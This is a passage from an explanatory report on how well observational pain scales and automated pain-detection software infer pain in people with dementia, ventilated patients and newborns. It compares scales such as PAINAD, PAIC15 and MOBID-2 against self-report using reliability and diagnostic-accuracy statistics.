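# How reliably machines can infer suffering from physiological signals in people who cannot speak

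## What is being inferred, and how the inference can be tested

Pain assessment means working out whether someone hurts, how badly, and whether treatment is helping. With most adults it starts with a question they can answer with yes or no, or with a number from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst pain imaginable). Many patients cannot answer. People with advanced dementia lose the ability to describe what they feel. Patients in intensive care may be sedated, have a brain injury, or have a breathing tube that stops them from speaking. Infants cannot talk yet. *Pain assessment tools in adults with communication disorders* also includes people with intellectual disabilities and patients who temporarily cannot communicate as they wake from an anaesthetic. The group has no sharp boundary, since some patients on ventilators are wide awake. *Generative AI as a bounded elicitation and evidence-synthesis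 layer for pain assessment* (Saravanan, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) also points out that someone with mild dementia may still give a meaningful self-report.

When a patient cannot answer, someone else has to infer pain from behaviour, the body or brain activity. Software now does part of this work. Cascella, Ponsiglione and colleagues (2025), in *Expert consensus on feasibility and application of automatic pain assessment*, surveyed 628 health workers, nearly all of them European, about systems that estimate pain from signals such as heart rate, skin conductance, facial expression and speech. Of four possible benefits, respondents agreed most strongly that such systems would help prevent both too much and too little pain relief in patients with limited communication. Such software is already widely used. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor* draws on 2,125,022 assessments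 of 89,230 nursing-home residents, which staff made between 2018 and 2023 with PainChek, a mobile app that combines automated reading of the face with a checklist. None of those residents could reliably report pain, so nobody could check the assessments by asking them.

### Nociception, pain, distress and suffering

Since 2020, the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) has defined pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with ...". The 1979 definition ended with "or described in terms of such damage". *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) explains that the task force dropped this phrase because it implied that a being must be able to talk to be in pain. The task force's first replacement, "perceived as such damage", risked excluding newborns, people with severe intellectual disabilities and most animals. A note to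 the current definition states that "inability to communicate does not negate the possibility" that a human or an animal feels pain.

Another of the notes separates pain from nociception, the nervous system's processing of actual or threatened tissue damage. *Physiological framework for non-invasive detection and objective nociception activity in communicative patients* (Ben Othman, Copot and colleagues, 2026) describes how nerve endings convert a harmful stimulus into electrical signals, which the spinal cord amplifies or damps on their way to the brain, where perception occurs last. According to UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain*, nociception may raise blood pressure or trigger a withdrawal reflex without any felt pain. Devor, in a note published with IASP's list of terms, recommends the word "nociception" for cases where a person cannot report, because it leaves open whether the person feels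 pain. Many people also report pain where doctors can find no tissue damage.

Suffering is broader than pain and covers any unpleasant experience that matters to the person having it, including fear, breathlessness and grief. This report uses "distress" when the cause is unknown. A nursing-home resident who shouts during a bath is probably distressed, but the cause could be an arthritic hip, cold water or being touched by a stranger, and a painkiller would help only with the hip. Instruments for measuring suffering in this broader sense are poor. *Biological research on mental pain, social pain and other pains* found that most studies of pain not felt primarily in the body used tools built to measure something else, such as loneliness or social anxiety.

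Cohen, Weisman and Quintner, in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, object that the definition ties pain to tissue damage and then allows exceptions. Another criticism matters more for inference. The philosophers Peter Singer, Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea, whom the task force consulted, wrote that the 1979 definition confused the question of what it is to be in pain with the question of how to tell that someone is. A grimace, a racing heart and the word "ouch" help answer the second question.

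### From a felt state to an action

Any judgement about the pain of someone who cannot speak follows the same steps. A felt state produces a signal in the body or in behaviour, an observer or a machine turns the signal into a score, someone compares the score with a threshold, and an action follows. For example, a newborn cries and grimaces after a nurse pricks its heel. An observer using the Neonatal Pain, Agitation and Sedation Scale (N-PASS) gives each of five items, including crying and facial expression, 0 to 2 points and adds them up. *Evaluation of Pain in Infants of the First 100 Days of Age* (Acikgoz, Yigit and Celik, 2026) describes a total of 3 or less as adequate pain control. If the total is higher, the nurse would consider pain relief.

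Errors can enter at every step. A person in pain may not show the expected signal if a sedative has slackened the face or an injury has paralysed the arms. Other conditions can also produce the signal. Saravanan and colleagues list delirium, breathlessness, fear, constipation and infection among those that a system could mistake for pain, and Ben Othman and colleagues note that stress, anxiety and medication also change heart rate and sweating. Scores also vary with who assigns them. In *Neonatal intensive care nurses’ assessment of preterm infants’ pain and sedation*, nurses and two researchers applied N-PASS to the same 190 observations of preterm infants. The nurses' average was 3.00 and the researchers' averages were 2.31 and 2.29, a difference that can change whether a score reaches a cut-off of 3.

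A score above the threshold also does not determine what to do. *Pain Assessment in the Patient Unable to Self-Report* (2024), which supports the position of the American Society for Pain Management Nursing, assumes that no valid and reliable objective measure of pain exists, so it recommends a hierarchy of evidence instead of any single number. *Assessing Pain Research* notes that patients without speech may have no way to agree with an assessment or contest it, so they may be unable to correct a mistake by objecting, as a speaking patient could.

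### Self-report as the reference standard

Researchers test a new measure by comparing it with a reference standard, a measure they treat as the truth. For pain, the reference standard is usually self-report, because pain is defined as an experience and only the person who has it has direct access to it. *Measuring pain intensity in older patients* cites the position of the Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine that clinicians should turn to observation only when communication difficulties or severe cognitive deficits make self-report unreliable.

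But self-report is also behaviour, and it has its own errors. Anxiety, fear and earlier pain can raise a rating. *Facial Expression-based Pain Detection* lists recall bias and the influence of culture and context, and notes that some patients understate their pain while others overstate it. Prkachin and Hammal (2021), in *Automated Assessment of Pain*, add that the metric properties of the ratings are uncertain, so the step from 2 to 3 may not equal the step from 7 to 8. Giving a rating also requires the ability to think of pain as a number. IASP's position is partly ethical. A 2019 draft of its notes held that a person's report of pain should be "accepted as such and respected", and the final text dropped "accepted as such".

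Among people with dementia who can still answer, the evidence on verbal pain ratings is mixed. *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia* reports good agreement between raters (0.81 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect), but the correlations that bear on validity range from 0.30 to 0.95. The choice of measure can also change the estimated prevalence of pain. One study of general-hospital patients with dementia, listed in a table of prevalence studies in *Chronic pain in Alzheimer disease and the role of neuroimmune interactions* (Malcangio and Sideris-Lampretsas, 2026), put the share in pain at 27 to 39% by self-report, 19% by observation at rest and 51% by observation during movement.

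### The measures of a good test

Comparing a yes-or-no test with a reference standard sorts people into four groups: those in pain whom the test flags (true positives, TP), those in pain whom it misses (false negatives, FN), those not in pain whom it flags (false positives, FP), and those not in pain whom it does not flag (true negatives, TN). Most of the figures in this field are calculated from these four counts.

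| Measure | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How far repeated measurements, or different raters, agree | Several exist; for two raters using categories, Cohen's kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) |
| Validity | How far a measure captures what it is meant to capture | No single formula; often a correlation (r, from −1 to 1) with another measure |
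| Sensitivity | Share of people in pain whom the test flags | TP / (TP + FN) |
| Specificity | Share of people not in pain whom the test leaves unflagged | TN / (TN + FP) |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who are in pain | TP / (TP + FP) |
| AUC | How well the score separates the two groups across all thresholds; 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect | Probability that a random person in pain scores higher than a random person not in pain, plus half the probability of a tie |

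Lowering the threshold identifies more people in pain but also produces more false alarms, so sensitivity rises as specificity falls. The AUC summarizes this trade-off across all possible thresholds.

Reliability is much easier to establish than validity. The two researchers who scored the preterm infants had almost identical averages, but their agreement does not show that they were right and the nurses wrong. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, by Bayne, Seth and colleagues, divides the validity of consciousness tests into kinds that also apply to tests for pain. Construct validity, the hardest to establish, is whether a test measures pain itself or something closely related, such as fear or arousal. Criterion validity is how well a test predicts an outcome that matters, and face validity is how well its results fit ordinary judgement.

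### Why a likely signal need not mean likely pain

A test with high sensitivity gives a signal for most people in pain. At the bedside the question is the reverse: given the signal, how likely is pain? The answer is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common pain is in the group. Writing p for the share of people in pain, Bayes' rule gives:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

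The share of a test's alarms that are correct depends on how common pain is among the patients tested. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. On a ward where 50 of 100 patients are in pain, it flags 45 of them and 10 of the others, so 82% of its alarms are correct. On a ward where 10 of 100 are in pain, it flags 9 of them and 18 of the others, so 33% are correct. The AUC is the same on both wards because it doesn't depend on the relative numbers of patients with and without pain, so a nurse who knows only the AUC cannot work out what share of alarms is likely to be correct.

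### From people who can report to people who cannot

This arithmetic assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when clinicians use the test on new patients. Nobody can check that directly in people who cannot speak, because researchers can validate a method against self-report only in people who are able to report. Bayne and colleagues describe the same problem for consciousness, where tests would be unnecessary if there were an independent way of knowing who is conscious. They stress that specificity depends on the population, so a sign that rarely produces false positives in one group may produce them often in another.

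Some evidence suggests such a shift in Alzheimer's disease. Malcangio and Sideris-Lampretsas review experiments in which people with the disease needed higher temperatures than healthy controls before they reported mild or moderate pain, yet rated that pain about as unpleasant. Their facial responses to pressure and electric stimuli, however, were exaggerated, so a face-reading system calibrated on healthy adults would tend to score their pain higher. Whether those scores would be too high depends on whether the disease has changed how pain feels or only how people show it, which cannot be determined from the face. The findings also vary between studies.

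Bayne and colleagues discuss three ways of justifying the use of a test in a new population. One is to present the new test as a variant of an accepted one. If a grimace that a nurse sees counts as evidence, so does a grimace that a camera detects. This assumes the accepted test is valid. Another is to rely on a theory of consciousness, but scientists take at least 22 seriously, and many of those were built around healthy adults. The third, which they develop furthest, is gradual. Researchers start with people who can report their experiences, see which independent tests agree, check whether the agreement holds in a neighbouring group, and revise their trust in each test as they go. Bayne and colleagues compare this to the history of the thermometer, which was first based on people's sense of hot and cold and later used to correct it. The gradual approach looks like the best of the three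 for pain, but it has one weakness. Heart rate, sweating and agitation can all respond to fear, so tests based on them could agree and still be wrong about pain.

Researchers can occasionally ask patients who cannot speak about their pain. Waydhas, Ull and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioral pain scale may not be reliable in awake non-verbal intensive care*, studied 75 ventilated patients who were awake and free of delirium but could not make themselves understood by gesture, writing or picture boards. A surgeon scored each patient's face, arm movements and tolerance of the ventilator on a scale from 3 (no pain) to 12. The patients then rated their own pain using an eye-tracking screen. The behavioural score had essentially no relation to the 0-to-10 self-report (r = −0.14), while two different self-reports agreed well with each other (r = 0.78). On average, the patients rated their pain at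 3.95 out of 10, while the surgeon's score was 3.25, close to the scale's minimum of 3.

That low average partly explains the missing correlation, since a score that hardly varies cannot closely track anything else. All the measurements took place at rest in one hospital, and 46 of the 75 patients had spinal cord injuries, although the result was the same in those without. For patients like these, a calm face and still arms were poor evidence that they were not in pain, though the scale may do better during painful procedures.

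### Where observational scales enter the machine

Software that estimates pain learns from labeled recordings. When patients cannot report their pain, the label is usually a score on an observational pain scale. Acikgoz and colleagues recorded 1,000 newborns, scored a few seconds of each recording with the N-PASS scale, and trained a model on one researcher's scores. On the 100 infants held back for testing, the model matched the N-PASS label for the presence of pain 82% of the time. A rater's random slips may average out over many recordings, but if hunger or fear is scored as pain on the scale, the model will learn the same error, and testing it against that scale will not reveal the problem.

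Researchers also use scales to test finished tools. Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025), in *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, compared the app with the Abbey Pain Scale, another observer's checklist, in 103 nursing-home residents. The review *Pain Cues in People With Dementia* lists what researchers checked each measure against. It often lists another scale, and sometimes lists none.

The same limit applies when a system's error, measured in points on a pain scale, is small. *AVPENet* (Naouali and El Othmani, 2026) trained and tested a system on the faces and voices of 213 adults and 215 newborns. On a 0-to-10 scale, its average error was 0.91 points for adults and 0.94 for newborns. Both figures measure how far the system's estimates were from the annotations used as ground truth. Newborns cannot rate their own pain, so their annotations could not have come from self-report.

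## How observers score pain in people with dementia

The scales behind these labels are mostly short checklists. In *Pain assessment for people with dementia*, Lichtner, Dowding and colleagues (2014) drew on eight earlier reviews and found 28 tools, 24 of which rely on an observer watching the patient. The more structured ones draw on guidance from the American Geriatrics Society, which lists six things to look at: the face, sounds and words, body movements, interactions with other people, daily routines and mental state. The tools differ in how many of these they cover, how long the observer watches and whether the patient sits still or moves.

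### PAINAD item by item

On the Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia scale (PAINAD), an observer scores each of five items from 0 to 2, for a total of 0 to 10. PrescQIPP's *Pain assessment in advanced dementia (PAINAD) scale*, a copy of the form with instructions, tells staff to watch the person for five minutes before scoring. They can do this while the person is resting, doing a pleasant activity or receiving care, or after the person has been given a painkiller.

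Mrs Novak, an invented resident, is 87 and has advanced dementia and an arthritic hip. After lunch she sits in an armchair, relaxed and blank-faced. She breathes quietly and now and then mutters in a complaining tone. Half an hour later two care workers help her stand. She breathes hard for a few seconds, groans loudly, screws up her face and pushes one of them away, then calms down when the other talks to her.

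| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | At rest | Standing up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing | Normal | Occasional laboured breathing, or a short spell of rapid deep breaths | Noisy laboured breathing, a long spell of rapid deep breaths, or breathing that swells and fades with pauses | 0 | 1 |
| Vocalisation | None, or neutral or pleasant | Occasional moan, or quiet speech in a negative tone | Repeated troubled calling out, loud moaning, crying | 1 | 2 |
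| Face | Smiling or blank | Sad, frightened, frowning | Grimacing | 0 | 2 |
| Body language | Relaxed | Tense, pacing, fidgeting | Rigid, fists clenched, knees pulled up, pushing away, striking out | 0 | 2 |
| Consolability | No need to console | Voice or touch distracts or reassures | Nothing consoles | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | | 1 | 8 |

Some of these points depend on what the observer does or knows. If a care worker had spoken to Mrs Novak in her chair and the muttering had stopped, she could have scored 1 for consolability too. Her resting total would then be 2, which some researchers use as the cut-off for pain. Under the instructions, observers must also disregard contractures (joints that have stiffened in a bent position) when scoring body language, so they need to know which of her joints were already stiff.

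She could also score 7 if her hip doesn't hurt but she is afraid of falling. She might breathe fast for a moment (1), call out repeatedly (2), look frightened (1), strike out (2) and calm down when someone holds her hand (1). The observer would have made no mistake, because a frightened face is one of the listed signs. According to PrescQIPP, a score of 1 or 2 on any item shows "some type of discomfort", which may not be pain. The developers gave no guidance on how to treat a person at each score.

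### Other ways to build a scale

The Australian Abbey Pain Scale has six items, each scored from 0 to 3. Four cover behaviour, one covers physiological changes such as a fast pulse, and one covers physical changes such as skin tears or pressure sores. Because of this last item, a resident can score points for a possible cause of pain as well as for signs of it. According to *Pain in elderly people with severe dementia* (Zwakhalen, Hamers and colleagues, 2006), the scale's developers set the bands for mild, moderate and severe pain by comparing total scores with nurses' overall impressions.

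The Pain Assessment Checklist for Seniors with Limited Ability to Communicate (PACSLAC) is much broader. The original has 60 items, including pacing, verbal aggression and changes in sleep, and the observer marks each as present or absent. Its developers interviewed professional carers and then asked nurses to complete the list from memory for someone they had looked after, so no patient took part directly. The revised version, PACSLAC-II, has 31 items but still takes more time and training than PAINAD, according to *Invariance of the PAINAD Scale Between the Black and White Residents* (Resnick, Van Haitsma and colleagues, 2021).

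DOLOPLUS-2 is a French scale adapted from one for young children. Its ten items, worth 0 to 3 points each, include sleep, verbal reactions and problem behaviour, and a total of 5 or more out of 30 counts as pain. The score describes how pain has developed over time, so the observer has to know the patient well. A temporary nurse on a first night shift could fill in PAINAD for Mrs Novak but would struggle with DOLOPLUS-2.

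In MOBID-2, a Norwegian scale, a carer guides the person through set movements, such as opening the hands, bending the knees and hips, and sitting up on the edge of the bed, and rates how intense the pain seems during each. A second part covers pain from the internal organs, head and skin. Mrs Novak's PAINAD score was 1 or 8 depending on when the observer came by, and guided movement removes that dependence on timing. However, the test itself may hurt, and some people are too frail for it.

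A European group assembled the Pain Assessment in Impaired Cognition scale (PAIC15) from items in 12 older scales. The observer scores five items each for face, body movements and voice, using four levels per item. Nurses often say they have no time for such forms, so *Development and Validation of a Short Version (PAIC6) of the Pain Assessment* (Schreiber, Kunz and colleagues, 2025) reduced the scale to six items: frowning, raising the upper lip, freezing, guarding, using pain-related words and groaning. The researchers first dropped five items that a nurse rarely or never scored in 59 people in Berlin, then two that fitted a statistical model of pain intensity badly. Six experts brought back groaning, which the model had excluded, and then voted on the remaining items.

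The Berlin group was an unusual group for this purpose because 40 of its 59 people had at most mild cognitive decline and only three had severe decline. The items for shouting and resisting care were dropped because the nurse never scored them in this group, yet people who have lost their speech may have few other ways to show pain. One of the six remaining items, using pain-related words, requires speech.

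Schreiber and colleagues then tested PAIC6 on data from 250 Dutch nursing-home residents, most of whom had severe dementia. PAIC6 correlated with PAINAD at 0.60, compared with 0.76 for the full PAIC15. The correlation between PAIC6 and PAIC15 was 0.83, but this is weak evidence that the short form can replace the long one, because the observers filled in only the long form and the researchers extracted the six items from it. For the same reason, the reduction from five minutes to about two is an estimate. The researchers suggested a cut-off of 2 points for pain because it labelled 51% of the residents as in pain, close to the 46 to 56% in earlier meta-analyses, but a similar percentage doesn't show that the cut-off identified the right residents.

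### Agreement, stability and internal consistency

Besides agreement between raters and stability when the same rater scores again, studies of these scales usually report internal consistency, which is how far the items rise and fall together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale with k items:

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Researchers usually accept an alpha of 0.70 or more. The figures below come from *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia*, a 2022 review by Toby Smith and Karmen Harvey. The ranges cover the studies they found.

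| Scale | Between raters | Same rater again | Cronbach's alpha | Overall evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAINAD | 0.79–0.94 | 0.71–0.89 | 0.65–0.84 | Limited |
| Abbey | 0.75–0.88 | 0.66–0.68 | 0.65–0.74 | Limited |
| PACSLAC | 0.52–0.96 | 0.86 | 0.77–0.87 | Moderate |
| PACSLAC-II | 0.63–0.86 | No figure | 0.74–0.77 | Moderate |
| DOLOPLUS-2 | 0.35–0.86 | 0.71 | 0.77–0.95 | Moderate |
| MOBID-2 | 0.94 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.82–0.84 | Moderate |

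For PAIC15, Schreiber and colleagues cite kappas of 0.91 to 0.93 between raters. PAIC6 had an alpha of 0.68 in the Dutch sample, slightly below the usual minimum, as is common for scales with few items.

Most of these numbers look good, but they depend heavily on what the patients were doing. Ellis-Smith, Evans and colleagues (2016), in *Measures to assess commonly experienced symptoms for people with dementia*, describe a study in which agreement on PAINAD was 0.80 during movement and only 0.24 at rest. The statistic was the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between patients:

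intraclass correlation = variance between patients / (variance between patients + variance from rater disagreement)

Suppose the variance from disagreement between raters is 1 both at rest and during movement. During movement, some residents score 0 and others 8, so the variance between residents might be 4, giving a reliability of 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80. At rest, nearly everyone scores 0 or 1, so the variance between residents might be 0.3, giving 0.3 / (0.3 + 1) = 0.23. The same amount of disagreement is larger relative to the differences between residents at rest, so a resting score is a poor guide to who is in more pain.

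How closely observers appear to agree also depends on the statistic used. Lichtner and colleagues found that some studies reported only the percentage of matching scores, which includes matches by chance, while many of the PAINAD figures were correlations. If one nurse always scores two points higher than another, their scores correlate perfectly although they never agree. For MOBID, the forerunner of MOBID-2, kappa ranged from 0.05 to 0.90 and the intraclass correlation from 0.70 to 0.96. Many of the studies were also small.

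Stability is harder to test than agreement because a low figure could mean that the rater was inconsistent or that the pain had changed, and the patient cannot say which. The standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in one score, is more useful at the bedside. Smith and Harvey give 1.4 points for MOBID-2 and report that the smallest change that matters clinically is three points. By the standard formula, two scores from the same person must differ by 1.96 × √2 × 1.4 = 3.9 points before error becomes an unlikely explanation. A nurse who sees one resident's score fall by three points after a painkiller therefore can't be confident that the pain has improved, though an average over many residents could show an improvement of that size. For DOLOPLUS-2, the same calculation gives 4.9 points, which is about the score at which a person is counted as being in pain.

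A high alpha can also mislead. In the Berlin study, two nurses watched the same people at the same time, and the alphas for their scores were 0.87 and 0.93. Schreiber and colleagues used the scores with the lower alpha, because the other nurse's item scores were so closely correlated that they seemed to miss finer differences in behaviour. That nurse may have formed one overall impression and scored every item to match it.

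### The 2022 COSMIN review

Smith and Harvey's review is the fullest comparison of these scales against a common standard, the COSMIN checklist (Consensus-based Standards for the selection of health Measurement Instruments). They first searched trial registers to see which pain measures researchers use. Of 188 trials, 56 measured pain in people with dementia. After removing general health questionnaires and tools for people without cognitive impairment, they were left with nine instruments or families of instruments, including self-report. They then found 51 studies that had tested these, with 5,924 participants from 21 countries. Thirty-three of the studies took place in care homes.

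Reviewers using COSMIN rate a study separately for each measurement property, such as reliability, internal consistency, construct validity and responsiveness (whether scores change when pain changes). For each property, they answer questions about how the researchers ran the study and rate each answer as very good, adequate, doubtful or inadequate. The lowest rating becomes the study's rating for that property, a rule known as "worst score counts". A study with 300 patients and the right statistics would still be rated doubtful for reliability if one of the reliability answers were doubtful.

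The reviewers then rated the combined evidence for each tool. "Strong" evidence required consistent findings from several good studies or one excellent one, "moderate" required several fair studies or one good one, and "limited" meant a single fair study. Only ALGOPLUS, a French scale for acute pain, had strong evidence, which came from one hospital study of 349 patients. The evidence was moderate for PACSLAC, PACSLAC-II, DOLOPLUS-2, MOBID, MOBID-2, the Checklist of Nonverbal Pain Indicators (CNPI) and the Facial Action Coding System, a detailed method for recording facial movements. It was limited for PAINAD, the Abbey scale and verbal self-report.

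These verdicts grade the quality of the research and are a poor guide to how well raters agree. CNPI was rated "moderate" with agreement between raters of 0.45 to 0.59, far below PAINAD's. Twelve studies had tested PAINAD, compared with four for PACSLAC-II. Both scales had very good evidence on agreement and internal consistency, adequate evidence on construct validity and inadequate evidence on responsiveness. PAINAD was also rated low on how well it works across cultures and whether its items form one dimension, which the review does not mention for PACSLAC-II. PAINAD may have been rated lower overall partly because researchers had tested more of its properties.

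Too few studies in the review allowed a comparison of how the scales work in mild and severe dementia. Many studies also did not record whether the pain was acute or chronic, or whether patients were taking painkillers.

### Why reviews rank the scales differently

Reviews have differed in how highly they rate PAINAD, although its figures for agreement between raters have hardly changed. In 2006 Zwakhalen and colleagues scored 12 scales from 0 to 2 on each of ten criteria. PAINAD, PACSLAC, DOLOPLUS-2 and another French scale tied for first place with 11 points out of 20. PAINAD got full marks for agreement between raters but none for sample size, because its first test involved 19 patients. PACSLAC's scores on these two criteria were the reverse, because nobody had yet measured agreement between its raters. The reviewers preferred PACSLAC and DOLOPLUS-2, citing their sensitivity and usefulness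 in practice as well as their scores.

Eight years later, Lichtner and colleagues recommended no tool because the samples were too small and there was no gold standard. In 2016, Ellis-Smith and colleagues ranked PAINAD and PACSLAC first. They wanted tools that care staff could use without clinical training, and they accepted only tools validated in English. MOBID-2 was not among the 12 pain tools they compared. Smith and Harvey started with the tools used in trials, applied the worst-score rule, and placed PAINAD in the lower group.

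How pain scales rank depends a good deal on which scales a review includes and which flaws it counts against them. There is reason to favour PAINAD for a busy ward with changing staff and MOBID-2 for a painkiller trial, since MOBID-2's measurement error is at least known.

More recent reviews are no more encouraging. A conference abstract by McLennan and colleagues in *Book of Posters* (Pagé, 2025) reports a COSMIN review of 26 tools, in which most of the studies were of low quality. Smrke (2025), in *JMIR Mental Health*, describes the scales' reliability as poor or unproven and the evidence for their validity as insufficient. The judgment on reliability is harsher than the agreement figures above warrant, at least for PAINAD and MOBID-2, but the judgment on validity is fair. Lee (2026), in *A Systematic Review Evaluating Pain Assessment Strategies for Patients*, asked whether dementia-specific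 scales improve pain management in emergency departments. Only one trial qualified, and PAINAD did not speed up pain relief in it.

### PAINAD in Black and White residents

Some studies have found that Black residents of US nursing homes have more pain than White residents and are less likely to receive treatment for it. A pain scale that worked differently in the two groups could add to the problem. Resnick and colleagues tested whether PAINAD did so in 553 residents of 55 nursing homes, about a quarter of them Black. Trained evaluators scored the residents during activities such as bathing, dressing or walking to the dining room.

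The researchers used a Rasch model, which places people and items on one scale, measured in logits, according to how often people score on each item. They used it to test whether any item was harder to score on for one group than for the other at the same overall level of pain behaviour. No gap exceeded their threshold of 1 logit. The largest, 0.87 logits, was for vocalisation, where Black residents were somewhat less likely to get points than White residents with similar totals. That gap is about twice its standard error, a borderline result for one item out of five.

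This is mildly reassuring, but the data had limited power to detect bias. The average score was 0.68 out of 10, and 75% of the residents showed so few signs of pain that the scale could not distinguish between them. The breathing item was only weakly related to the others. The method also cannot detect bias that affects all five items equally. If observers missed a third of the pain behaviour in Black residents on every item, the comparison would show no difference. Culture can also affect both how patients show pain and how raters interpret it. *Cross-cultural reliability of Chinese and Dutch PAIC15 pain observations* examines this for PAIC15.

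Resnick and colleagues suggest adding items such as resisting care or hitting out when someone turns the person in bed, to distinguish between residents with low scores. Resisting care was one of the items removed from PAIC6 in Berlin, so the two teams' results conflict, probably because they studied people at very different stages of dementia.

### How raters can agree and still be wrong

Two trained observers watching Mrs Novak stand up would probably give her similar scores whether her hip hurt or she was afraid of falling, because they would see the same behaviour and apply the same definitions. Lichtner and colleagues list boredom, hunger, depression and disorientation among the other possible causes of such behaviour.

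A small model shows how far agreement and validity can come apart. Treat each score as the sum of pain, other distress and the rater's own slips, and assume that the three vary independently. Then:

agreement between raters = (pain variance + distress variance) / total variance

correlation of the score with pain = √(pain variance / total variance)

If pain contributes 6 units of the variance in scores, other distress 2 and observers' slips 1, agreement between observers is 8 / 9 = 0.89 and the scores' correlation with pain is 0.82. If the contributions are 1, 7 and 1, agreement is still 0.89, but the correlation with pain drops to 0.33. An agreement study therefore can't distinguish the two cases. Better training would reduce slips and push agreement towards 1, but the scale could still be measuring mostly other distress, such as fear.

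Comparing one scale with another is a weaker test than it seems, because many of the scales are related. PAINAD is an adaptation of an older scale for discomfort in Alzheimer's disease, and part of the early evidence for PAINAD was its correlation of 0.76 with that scale. The Abbey scale also includes items from the older scale. Zwakhalen and colleagues left the older scale out of their review because they considered discomfort different from pain, but they included both scales derived from it.

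Scores that fall after pain treatment are better evidence, since a painkiller should do more for a sore hip than for a fear of falling. Saravanan and colleagues note that MOBID-2 has passed a test of this kind. But a drug that makes people drowsy would also lower the score. Smith and Harvey rated the evidence on responsiveness as inadequate for MOBID-2, PAINAD and the Abbey scale. The most direct check is to compare scores with what patients report. In 2006, Zwakhalen and colleagues rated 12 scales on agreement with a gold standard of this kind, and none earned any points.

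## Whether a high score means pain

In *Probable Pain on the Pain Assessment in Impaired Cognition (PAIC15) Instrument*, Van der Steen, Westzaan and colleagues (2021) later made this comparison for PAIC15, the 15-item European scale, to find the score at which staff should suspect pain. In 37 Dutch nursing homes, trainee physicians, sometimes helped or replaced by nurses, observed 238 residents with dementia. They filled in PAINAD, then PAIC15, then the DS-DAT, the older discomfort scale from which PAINAD partly derives. After completing all three scales, they asked each resident whether they were in pain at that moment and, if so, how much. The observers then gave an overall verdict, which could take the resident's answer into account. About two months later, they went back to 137 of the residents.

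### PAIC15 and PAINAD against self-report

Of the 238 residents, 197 could say whether they were in pain, and about a quarter of those said yes. The table shows how closely PAIC15 scores followed the other measures.

| PAIC15 compared with | Correlation, first round | Correlation, second round | AUC, first round | AUC, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAINAD | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| DS-DAT (discomfort) | 0.69 | 0.63 | No figure | No figure |
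| Observer's overall verdict | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Self-report | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

The 95% confidence interval for the first-round AUC against self-report runs from 0.49 to 0.67, so that result is compatible with chance. The figures against PAINAD are much better, but the same observer usually completed both scales within minutes, and many of the items overlap.

For screening, the researchers recommended a cut-off of 3 points out of 45. Compared with self-report, this cut-off had a sensitivity of 69% in the first round and 71% in the second, with specificities of 49% and 61%. In the first round, 109 of the residents who could answer scored 3 or more, and 33 of them (30%) reported pain. Of the 88 who scored lower, 15 (17%) reported pain. Overall, about 24% of these residents reported pain. A PAIC15 score of 3 or more, based on about three minutes of observation, therefore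 raised the chance that a resident would report pain by about six percentage points, and a lower score reduced it by about seven.

The correlations were tiny partly because so few residents were in pain. Of the 177 who rated their pain, 150 rated it zero. A bigger reason is probably that the observers seldom watched residents during care, so they often couldn't score the item for resisting care. Van der Steen and colleagues cite an earlier hospital study in which PAINAD had a low or negligible correlation with self-report at rest, but a correlation of about 0.5 during movement. Even a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation in self-reports unexplained (1 − 0.5² = 0.75).

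PAINAD has also done poorly in general hospitals. Dunford, West and Sampson (2022), in *Psychometric evaluation of the Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia scale*, analysed data on 230 people with dementia in two London hospitals. Agreement between raters was 0.92 at rest and 0.98 during movement. Agreement with the patients' own ratings was only 0.29, measured by Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of patients in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

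If no patients had tied, a tau of 0.29 would mean that PAINAD ranked about 65% of pairs of patients in the same order as their own ratings did, compared with 50% by guessing. Scores rose during movement, as they should on a pain scale, but they would also rise if movement frightened people. Schreiber and colleagues, relying on earlier work, credit PAINAD with high validity, particularly in its agreement with self-report. The London result is a reason to doubt that those earlier findings hold for people ill enough to be in hospital.

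### The 26 false alarms in the UK study

People with the most severe dementia often can't give a usable self-report, so Jordan (2008), in *The Assessment of Good Practice in Pain Management in Severe Dementia*, used clinical judgement as the reference standard. The 79 participants lived in four nursing homes in north-east England. Jordan and a nurse watched each participant at rest, during a meal and during care such as washing or dressing. One filled in PAINAD while the other used the Disability Distress Assessment Tool (DisDAT), a list of that resident's signs of distress. Jordan then decided whether pain explained the behaviour, using medical notes, conversations with staff and, where necessary, repeat observations and a physical examination. A PAINAD score above 2 on any of the three occasions counted as an alarm.

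Jordan judged that 13 residents were in pain, and 12 of them scored above 2 at least once. According to the abstract, another 26 scored above 2 without being in pain. That makes 38 residents with high scores, although the abstract's wording suggests 39. The next table compares these results with the Dutch ones.

| Test and reference standard | In pain, flagged | In pain, missed | Not in pain, flagged | Not in pain, unflagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
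|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIC15 of 3 or more, self-report, first round | 33 | 15 | 76 | 73 | 69% | 49% | 30% |
| PAIC15 of 3 or more, self-report, second round | 15 | 6 | 35 | 54 | 71% | 61% | 30% |
| PAIC15 of 4 or more, self-report, first round | 25 | 23 | 57 | 92 | 52% | 62% | 30% |
| PAIC15 of 4 or more, self-report, second round | 13 | 8 | 28 | 61 | 62% | 69% | 32% |
| PAINAD above 2, Jordan's judgement | 12 | 1 | 26 | 40 | 92% | 61% | 32% |

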